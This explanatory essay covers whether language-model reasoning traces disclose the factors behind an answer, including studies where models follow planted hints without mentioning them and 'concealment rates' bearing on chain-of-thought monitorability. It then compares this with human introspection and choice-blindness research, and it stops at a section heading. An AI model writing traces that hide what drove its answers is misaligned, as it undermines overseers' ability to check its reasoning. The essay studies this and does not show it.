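# When AI reasoning traces omit the factors that drove a decision

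## What a reasoning trace is and what it can leave out

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question immediately or write out some working first. That working is the reasoning trace, which researchers usually call a chain of thought (CoT). At first, people had to ask for a trace with an instruction such as "think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to write one by default, which makes them better at solving hard problems.

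A reasoning trace can leave out the factor that decided the answer, even when it reads like a good account of how the model got there. Many people still use traces as such accounts. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or the safety argument relied on the trace being a true record of the model's computation.

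### A working space that looks like an explanation

Models write in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To choose a token, the model runs a limited amount of computation over everything in front of it, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. It appends the token and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

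where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Only the text carries over from one round to the next. (Models do cache intermediate results for speed, but the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the text.) So when a problem needs more computation than one round allows, the model has to put partial results into the text and pick them up again later.

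Levy and colleagues compare a model writing a reasoning trace to a person in a room with a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results, but they would also do several sums mentally and note only the outcome, and they might use abbreviations that nobody else understands. They would need the board to do the work, but a visitor who read it as an account of their thinking would misunderstand it.

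Their other example comes from arithmetic. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each one from all those before it. The first five numbers are then the program's trace on the way to 42. The program needs all five, yet the list doesn't reveal the rule. A different program could compute two numbers per round and write down only the second. Another could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when it reads. All three programs reach 42. The analogy shows what a working space can be like, but it can't settle the empirical question of whether real models do anything as odd as the add-ten scheme.

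Some evidence suggests that readers misjudge real traces. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces for simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted sentence counted as a cause of it. Eighty participants then tried to pick the cause out of four candidates, and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This result covers only how one sentence in a trace affects another. In the sample question, the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and deleting it changes what the model remarks on next but may not change the final answer.

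Users of commercial products often don't see the reasoning trace itself. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text its Claude models return is a summary, never the raw chain of thought. A factor missing from the summary may still have been in the trace.

### Two routes from prompt to answer

When the model writes its answer it has both the prompt and the trace in front of it. Anything in the prompt can therefore reach the answer in two ways:

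- prompt → trace → answer
- prompt → answer

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied causal mediation analysis to this picture. The method splits an effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through something in between, here the trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use it on hints, which are cues to a particular answer that an experimenter plants in the prompt. Say the hint is a remark that a professor favours option B. Ask the question without the remark ($x$) and keep the trace ($c$). Ask it with the remark ($x_h$) and keep that trace too ($c_h$). Then mix them. With $p$ as the probability the model gives to B,

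$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the remark is added to the prompt but the trace written without it is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the trace written with the remark is used but the remark is left out of the prompt. In the main experiments with the professor remark, on three small models, the indirect effect was above zero in every setting, even though the traces never mentioned the remark. So a factor can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention it.

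A hint can influence a trace that never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took traces that had ended on a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted longer and longer opening stretches of each trace into a prompt with no hint, and let the model continue 100 times from every point. The share of hinted answers mostly rose gradually, with no single sentence accounting for the increase. The rise alone doesn't prove that the hint was responsible, because any trace that ends on an answer will push the model towards it once enough of the trace is in the prompt. Establishing the hint's effect requires comparing answers with and without it. Macar and colleagues call this effect "nudged reasoning", in which the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. Across their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30%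 less often when a hint was present.

The same picture gives exact meanings to "sufficient" and "necessary". Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write $P$, $C$ and $A$ for prompt, trace and answer. A trace is *sufficient* if the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, $H(A \mid C)$, is low, so that someone who saw only the trace could predict the answer. It is *necessary* if changing the trace changes the answer. A trace that ends with "so it must be B" is almost automatically sufficient, even if the model would have picked B with no trace at all. Only an intervention can establish necessity, and some traces turn out not to be necessary. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measured inside the network how strongly the trace's tokens affect the answer, and found cases where models wrote a plausible trace but barely relied on it.

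Jia and colleagues add a further condition, *completeness*, which requires that the prompt carry almost no extra information about the answer once the trace is known, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. A trace can meet this condition and still omit a factor that influenced the answer. Suppose a hint affects the answer only by changing which facts the model recalls. The trace then accounts for the answer completely, but a reader never learns from it that there was a hint.

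### What "faithful" can mean

People call a trace faithful for at least three reasons. It may be *plausible*, meaning that a reader finds it a convincing route to the answer. The answer may *depend* on it, meaning that altering or removing the trace would change the answer. Or the trace may *disclose* the factors that influenced the answer. Plausibility is the easiest to check and reveals the least about the model. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) divides the tests that treat a trace as a whole into tests of dependence and tests of disclosure.

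An answer can depend on a reasoning trace that omits a factor behind the decision. Suppose a model has to choose between two chair suppliers. North scores 9 for price and 4 for warranty, while South scores 5 and 8. The prompt also mentions that the buyer's brother owns South. Without that remark, the model would weight price at 0.6 and warranty at 0.4, and North would win by 7.0 to 6.2. With it, the model weights price at 0.4 and warranty at 0.6, and South wins by 6.8 to 6.0. The trace states the weights, does the sums correctly and recommends the supplier with the higher total. Changing a number in the sums can change the recommendation, so the answer depends on the trace, but the trace never mentions the brother. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit of their own method in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*. They keep only traces whose alteration hurts the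 model's performance, and note that these traces may still omit relevant computation.

In the reverse case, the trace correctly discloses what moved the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on the trace. For example, a model rates a poem out of ten, and the prompt mentions that an earlier judge gave it an 8. The model writes in its trace that the earlier 8 settles the matter, and it answers 8. It still answers 8 if the trace is deleted and it has to answer immediately, or if the trace is edited to say that the earlier score was 3.

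The poem trace is also a case of post-hoc rationalization, which is reasoning produced to justify an answer that was already settled. The justification may be true, although the term usually suggests a cover story. Post-hoc rationalization is also hard to diagnose by reading. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts annotated more than 1,000 traces and attributed about 42% of the unfaithful ones to post-hoc reasoning. The experts agreed closely, but they relied on signs in the text because nobody can observe the model's internal process directly. Their agreement shows only that a trace looks like a rationalization.

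The same trace, word for word, can appear whether or not the model's answer depended on it, as an example from Barez and colleagues illustrates. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the answer is 30 cm. The experimenter adds a false line to the prompt: 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model derives the sides correctly but copies 32 into its last step and answers 32, without mentioning the false line. Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of dependence, since the steps shown are not the real reason for the answer. One could test this by changing the last step of the trace back to 30 and letting the model answer again. If it now answers 30, the answer did depend on the trace, and only disclosure failed. If it still answers 32, the false line influenced the answer directly.

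Barez and colleagues call a trace "faithful" only if its steps are relevant, the answer depends on them, it discloses all the critical causes, and its reasoning is sound. (They waver on the last requirement, since a trace can accurately reflect a model's bad reasoning.) Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful merely because it omits a hint. They argue that any short text compresses a huge computation, so such omissions make it incomplete. Much of this disagreement is about what "faithful" should mean. Dependence matters to someone who wants to know whether the model used its written reasoning, while disclosure matters to someone checking a hiring model for bias. If the trace leaves out the influence of an applicant's ethnicity, calling it "incomplete" instead of "unfaithful" does little to help the person checking.

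### Counting omissions

A *factor* is anything in the input or the model whose change would have changed the answer. By that definition the question itself is a factor, and so is every "not" in it, and nobody minds if a trace passes over those. Experimenters therefore choose a factor that a reader would want to know about, often a hint, and measure two rates. The *influence rate* is the share of cases in which the factor changes the answer, after subtracting changes that happen by chance. The *disclosure rate* is the share of those influenced cases in which the trace says so. An *omission* is an influenced case in which it does not, so

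$$\text{omission rate} = \text{influence rate} \times (1 - \text{disclosure rate})$$

A model with 40% influence and 25% disclosure has an omission rate of 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. A second model with 60% influence and 50% disclosure has the same omission rate. The second model is influenced more often, but someone reading its traces would catch half of the influenced cases, compared with a quarter for the first.

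Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave simple hints to eleven models and found no significant correlation between how often a model followed a hint and how often it then left the hint out of its reasoning trace. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but had a middling concealment rate, while GPT-5.5 had the highest concealment rate but followed hints only moderately often. Neither rate can clearly serve as a proxy for the other, though eleven models are too few to rule out a modest link.

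Correcting for hinted answers the model would have given anyway can change both the disclosure rate and the number of omissions. If a model gives the hinted answer on 50 questions out of 100, and 10 of those traces mention the hint, the uncorrected figures are 20% disclosure and 40 omissions. But if the model picks those same options 10 times without hints, the hint accounts for only 40 answers, so disclosure is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and there are 30 omissions. Dhoot and colleagues make this kind of correction by subtracting the no-hint rate from the rate of concealed following (here 40 − 10 = 30). The result is correct as long as the answers the model would have given anyway are in traces that don't mention the hint.

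A baseline corrects the totals but doesn't show which individual answers the hint changed. Models normally choose each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so the same prompt produces different traces and sometimes different answers. Macar and colleagues ran each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept the 40 questions on which the hint raised the hinted answer's share by more than ten percentage points. Suppose that on one such question, B comes up in 30% of runs without the hint and 70% with it. If the hint never pushes the model away from B, there is a 40 in 70 chance that it made the difference in a given hinted run that ended in B. Rereading the trace can't establish whether it did.

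Many studies have far fewer runs. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The total of 41,832 runs works out to one run without a hint and one run per hint for each model on each question. Young counted a hint as influential if it changed the answer. Setting the randomness to zero removed most of the chance variation between runs. But when two options are nearly tied, any change in the prompt's wording might change the answer, even if the new wording doesn't suggest one.

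Disclosure also varies from run to run. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled repeatedly, one small model's chance of mentioning the professor remark at least once rose to nearly 90% within 16 tries, but extra tries barely helped for hints placed in metadata. Young reports that disclosure rates for the same 10,276 influenced cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, depending on which of three methods was used to classify mentions.

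## When people misreport the causes of their choices, and when they report them correctly

Psychologists were studying omissions in people's explanations long before anyone looked for them in reasoning traces, and their experiments work much like the ones with planted hints. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gathered the best-known evidence and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. Later work suggests that this conclusion is too broad, although people do still omit causes of their choices.

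### Real causes missed and false ones named

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passersby looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which pair was the best quality and explained why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In a study of four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to prefer those further to the right. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by accident, after they tried and failed to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

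Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. That is less of a worry in their word-association study, in which 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such questions, learning the related word pairs raised the average share of students giving the target word from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said "Tide", students said it was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it or they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

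Some of those explanations may have been true. At those average rates, about half of the cued students who said "Tide" would have said it without the cue, and their mother's detergent might fully explain their answer. The others needed the cue, but they may also have needed the mother's detergent. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants were often right to think that something else mattered more than the cue.

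When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who claimed an influence by the estimated number who were influenced. This ratio resembles a disclosure rate, except that the students who claimed an influence weren't necessarily the ones influenced. It ranged from 0% for some target words to 244% for another, where more than twice as many students claimed an influence as were estimated to have been influenced. The direct question got more students to mention the pairs, but their answers didn't match the pairs' real effect.

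People also name causes that had no effect. In another study, 90 students rated a documentary, and some of them watched it while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on the ratings, but 55% of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of theirs. Fewer students (27%) blamed a badly focused projector, which had no detectable effect either.

### Explanations that an outsider could give

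Nisbett and Wilson's theory is that people asked for a cause judge which causes are plausible, rather than remembering how they decided. They base this judgment on beliefs they share with those around them about what usually leads to what. For example, someone asked why they enjoyed a party may say that they liked the people there. On this theory, they have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that nobody they strongly dislike was there. This may feel like introspection, but a stranger could do nearly all of the same guesswork.

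This explains both kinds of error. People find it more plausible that they prefer a stocking for its knit than for its place on the table, and they find the noise of a power saw a plausible reason to dislike a film. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially blind to what they call the mechanics of judgment: the order in which options appear, their position, the contrast with whatever came just before, and anchors, which are starting values that pull an estimate towards them. They also expected many correct reports. If a stranger hits you, you will know why you dislike him, because the cause is obvious and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. But anyone watching would give the same explanation, so your being right is no evidence that you looked inward.

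Outside observers therefore provide the key test. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long application file for a job at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed in whether the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. The experimenters also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged the applicant on four qualities and said how these facts had influenced each judgment. The observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew that she was attractive. The experimenters averaged the answers and compared them with the true effects, which they measured by comparing readers who had received each fact with readers who hadn't.

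| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but observers could also identify these influences, and their guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. On the other three judgments, the readers were no more accurate than the observers, and both groups were mostly wrong. Nisbett and Wilson argue that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could guess from a general description.

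I would be a mistake to lean on the individual numbers in the table.

 

Each correlation covers only five facts, so a correlation of 0.14 has a rough 95% interval from −0.85 to 0.91. Smith and Miller (1978) objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that several of the studies behind the theory used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes.

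Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson define a cause in a way that participants can't observe. In these experiments, a fact has an effect if people who received it answer differently, on average, from people who didn't. A woman who read about the spilled coffee can say how she reacted to it, but she never read the file without the coffee and can only guess how she would have rated that applicant. Smith and Miller add that the theory can't be proved wrong as it stands. They have a point, since Nisbett and Wilson attribute correct reports to shared beliefs that happen to be right. Comparing participants with observers does provide a test, because the theory would be in trouble if participants explained their answers more accurately. But Nisbett and Wilson allow that participants can do better than observers when they know private facts, such as what they were paying attention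 to.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that agreement with observers is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own cognitive processes. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A reader might know by introspection that the credentials impressed her, while an observer merely guesses that they would, so the agreement about intelligence is nearly useless as evidence against introspection. Agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence, because there is no obvious reason why introspection should produce the same mistakes that outsiders make.

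Another criticism is that researchers usually infer that people were unaware of an influence from their failure to report it, so a poor questionnaire can make a conscious influence look unconscious. Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed several fields of research in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* and concluded that many studies had measured awareness too weakly to support their claims. They call for measures that are reliable, are taken immediately after the decision, detect whatever the person does know, and ask about the information that drove the choice.

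That last requirement matters for the stocking study. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have carried over a shopping habit of holding off on the first garments they see and favouring later ones. Suppose a shopper looks from left to right and the last pair strikes her as the best. Position affects her choice only through the order in which she looks. If she says she chose on quality, she may be correctly describing what she had in mind, but she leaves out the factor that made the difference. Her answer wouldn't help anyone find out why the rightmost stockings sell so well. The study is therefore good evidence that people omit causes of their choices, but much weaker evidence that they can't observe their own thinking.

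Sher and Winkielman (2014), replying to Newell and Shanks, agree that the evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think the review understates how much evidence there is. Using information and reporting that one has used it are different abilities, and Sher and Winkielman argue that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people sometimes do one without the other.

### Thinking aloud and answering "why"

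All the participants so far explained themselves afterward. Nisbett and Wilson say that their studies don't cover what people could report if someone interrupted them mid-thought or trained them to pay attention. Ericsson and Simon (1980) addressed that gap in *Verbal Reports as Data* with a model of where verbal reports come from.

In their model, people can report only information they have attended to, not the rest of their mental processing. This information stays briefly in short-term memory (working memory, in more recent terms), which holds perhaps four familiar items. Some of it passes into long-term memory, from which people can sometimes retrieve it.

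If you multiply 17 by 45 in your head, you might work out 7 × 45, carry a 3, arrive at 315, add 450 and get 765. Each of these numbers passes through short-term memory, so you could say it aloud as you went or recall it just afterwards. But when most adults add 3 and 4, they retrieve the 7 directly, so they have no intermediate step to describe if someone asks how they did it.

What the experimenter asks for then makes a large difference. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation:

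- At Level 1, people say aloud words that are already in their minds.
- At Level 2, they also put images or other non-verbal thoughts into words, which can take extra time.
- At Level 3, they have to filter, explain or infer, for example by giving a reason for every move.

Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that Levels 1 and 2 don't change the course of thought, though Level 2 may slow it down. Level 3 can change it, because people have to produce information they wouldn't otherwise have needed. In an experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart and 20 worked in silence. Those who thought aloud took about 50% longer but solved just as many problems. Asking for reasons had a different effect in an experiment by Gagné and Smith with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. People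 who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards. A follow-up by Wilder and Harvey found the same benefit when people gave their reasons silently, so it came from looking for reasons and not from speaking.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the prediction on a much larger scale in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* Their meta-analysis combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the same task silently. Thinking aloud had an effect on performance of r = −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved performance, and people tended to take longer with every kind of reporting. These results are evidence that thinking aloud doesn't disturb thinking,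 but they don't establish that the reports are complete, since a person could solve a problem exactly as they would in silence and still leave out half of their thoughts.

Ericsson and Simon expect several kinds of gap in people's reports of their own thinking. Recognition happens too fast to leave intermediate steps. Practice removes steps that a beginner would have noticed, so an expert may have less to report than a novice. People also tend to report less, or fall silent, when a task puts them under heavy strain. So although a demanding task can force someone to work through steps they could report, it can also leave them too busy to report them.

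When people are questioned afterwards, the wording of the question affects how reliable their answers are. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. If the person mentions X unprompted while describing the attempt, they more likely remember using it. Answers to a general "why" question are the least reliable, because the person may never have attended to the cause and can then only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think Nisbett and Wilson's participants were inferring their answers in this way.

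Both accounts discuss a classic 1931 experiment by Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. One solution was to fix a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how the idea had come to them, they said things like "It just dawned on me". One, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

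Nisbett and Wilson read this as a failure of introspection. Ericsson and Simon point out, as others had not, that the people who failed to report the hint had experienced the solution as a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did report it. That pattern fits a hint that triggered the solution at once and left no trace in memory. But forgetting can't explain everything Maier found. Before giving some people the real hint, a moving cord, he showed them a decoy, a weight twirled on a cord, which he had established didn't help solve the problem. All of them credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part. A gap in memory explains why they missed the real cause, and Nisbett and Wilson's theory explains why they named the decoy instead, since a weight on a cord seems like a plausible source for the idea of a pendulum.

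### Choices that people can explain

If people only guessed at the causes of their choices, they would identify them no more accurately than well-informed observers. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table described both homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

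To check these ratings, the researchers needed the weights that people had really used, and they estimated them from the choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is a weighted sum:

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

Here $x_i$ is the home's score on attribute $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, home B scores 0.3 and 0.6, and the two are otherwise equal. Someone with weights of 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen values these features at 0.395 in A and 0.345 in B, so they prefer A. Someone who weights them equally prefers B. A single choice of A is therefore evidence against equal weights, and a long series of choices narrows down all nine weights. Morris and colleagues simulated choosers with known weights to confirm that their procedure could recover those weights.

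They also allowed for shortcuts. Some people decide based on a single attribute, some treat every attribute they care about as equally important, and some consider only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have counted accurate descriptions of shortcuts as wrong.

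The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones and found good agreement. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films, in which participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen. About half of the people in the home studies had relied on one attribute and only needed to name it, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, while guessing would have been correct about 17% of the time.

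The observers in these studies were much better placed to be accurate than those in the job-application experiment, because each one saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for a more accurate account of them. Their average correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at about 0.63 and 0.32. So the choosers knew something that their choices and common sense didn't reveal.

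Accurate reports may not come from introspection. A person might already know that they hate small homes and infer that size affected their choice. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films gave no better reports, and observers who resembled their chooser in background did no better than other observers. They accept that neither finding rules it out.

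The results surprised the field. When the researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and the highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it, not even participants' ratings of their own capacity for insight.

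These findings conflict less with the stocking study than they seem to. People saw every attribute in a table when they chose, and the questionnaire listed them all again. Each was also a respectable reason to rent a home. Nisbett and Wilson would expect accurate reports under these conditions, although they would not expect the choosers to be so much more accurate than the observers. Nobody asked participants whether the order of the homes affected their choice, or about any other influence from outside the table. Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues, and warn that attributes may be harder to report when they aren't stated explicitly.

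People did much worse with food in Farber (2026), a student thesis. In it, 471 people made 27 choices between two foods that differed on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute estimated from their choices to have mattered most, compared with 11.1% expected by chance. Food may be harder to introspect about than housing. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, and Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 to measure an individual's weights accurately, so some of Farber's participants may have been right about themselves when the estimate was wrong.

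### A hard problem with an easy answer

Wason and Evans (1975), in *Dual Processes in Reasoning?*, found that people can misreport the causes of their choices even on a logic problem, the card selection task. People can't reliably solve a logic problem without working through the steps, whereas choosing a home has no correct answer and so doesn't force anyone to reason in a particular way.

In one reasoning task, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show R, K, 4 and 9. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test the rule "If a card has an R on one side, it has a 4 on the other". Only a card with an R and a number other than 4 can break this rule. A second version is "If a card has an R on one side, it does not have a 4 on the other", which only a card with both an R and a 4 can break.

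| Visible side | Could it break "if R, then 4"? | Could it break "if R, then not 4"? |
|---|---|---|
| R | Yes, if the back isn't a 4 | Yes, if the back is a 4 |
| K | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes, if the back is an R |
| 9 | Yes, if the back is an R | No |

The correct choice is R and 9 for the first rule, and R and 4 for the second. People tend to choose R and 4 for both. A simple shortcut, picking the cards mentioned in the rule, accounts for this. The word "not" changes which cards are correct but not which cards are mentioned, so the shortcut gives a wrong answer to the first rule and a right answer to the second.

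Wason and Evans gave people both versions and asked them to explain their choices. On the rule with "not", people tended to explain, correctly, that an R with a 4 would prove the rule false. On the rule without it, they tended to choose the matching cards again, but now explained that an R with a 4 would prove the rule true. Even people who had just explained the first problem correctly failed to apply the same reasoning to the next one. If looking for a counterexample had produced their first answer, it should have led them to choose the 9 on the second problem. Wason and Evans concluded that a quick matching process had picked the cards, and that people had then constructed a justification to fit the choice.

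This is an inference from the pattern of answers, since nobody observed people choosing before they reasoned. Perhaps the word "not" prompts some people to think about counterexamples, and they lose the idea when the word is gone. Asking for reasons is also a Level 3 request in Ericsson and Simon's terms, so the written reasons may differ from what people would have said while thinking aloud. The matching account has the advantage of explaining both sets of choices, including the correct ones, with one habit.

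The contrast with 17 × 45 shows why difficulty alone doesn't guarantee reasoning. Getting to 765 without some intermediate product is very hard, so a correct answer is good evidence that the person did the work. The card task also takes several steps to solve properly, but it has only sixteen possible selections, and a shortcut will always produce one of them. On the rule with "not", the shortcut produces the correct selection, so a person can give a perfect explanation for a choice they didn't reason their way to.

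## How people and language models justify choices they did not make

Some of the students who told Nisbett and Wilson that they had said "Tide" because their mothers used it may have been right, but nobody could tell which. An experimenter can remove this doubt by secretly swapping the option a person chose for the one they rejected, then asking them to explain their choice. A reason that fits only the rejected option can't be why they chose the other one. People often don't object to the swap, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

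### Swapped faces, jams and opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) made the swap with a card trick. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. For three of these pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face. He slid across the card hidden behind the chosen photograph and covered the original with his sleeve.

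Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the swaps they said afterwards they had noticed are included. They caught more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Among those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would spot such a swap if someone tried it on them.

Raters then compared the explanations for swapped and genuine choices without knowing which were which, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations. Some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected, such as saying they liked the woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were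 holding looked solemn.

The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, had 180 supermarket shoppers taste two jams and smell two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so an experimenter could make the swap by turning it over. Shoppers objected immediately to about 14% of the swaps. Detection rose to about a third when the count included later claims to have noticed and remarks that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers caught no more than half of the swaps. Telling shoppers they could take their choice home didn't improve detection, and with tea, those told this caught fewer swaps (20%) than those who weren't (46%).

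People can also justify moral opinions they did not express. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, then to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Before they did so, a slip of paper peeled off the questionnaire and uncovered reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to. People corrected fewer than half of these reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said. They corrected more reversals when their opinion was stronger, but still missed 31% of those where they had chosen an extreme end of the scale. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues,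 2013) reports a similar survey about party politics during a Swedish election campaign, in which people detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

These detection rates depend on people speaking up. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many people notice the swap but keep quiet. They ran two versions of the experiment on a computer, then told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs.

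| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people objected to at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Remaining swaps that people identified later | 83% | 29% |

Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened even after swaps they didn't mention. Those who hadn't mentioned a swap typically said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the mismatches were part of the experiment.

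Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they didn't report. But that average comes mostly from the colour photographs, and the figure is much lower for faces, which are closer to the original experiment. Some people may also have identified the swapped pairs only after learning about the trick. And people using a computer can easily explain a mismatch as a wrong key press, while people holding a photograph can't. So choice blindness is probably less common than the early studies suggested, but nobody knows by how much.

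Confabulation is a sincere but false account, so people who notice the swap and justify the choice anyway are playing along rather than confabulating, though they still manage to explain a choice they didn't make. Ten people in the colour-photograph experiment never objected to the swap, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture in front of them.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how likeable 20 faces were, and the experimenters then altered three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed about 41% of the changes. But when the experimenters later revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, people gave the altered figure only 3% of the time. In an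 Argentine study of political opinions, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change. People can therefore retain some information about their original choice and still not object when it is altered.

*Depolarizing American voters*, a study that gave people false feedback about their survey answers, suggests that participants treat the answers as their own behaviour and infer the reasons behind them. In this account, as in Nisbett and Wilson's, people look for a plausible reason and can find one whether or not they made the choice.

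### Annotators who explained the wrong response

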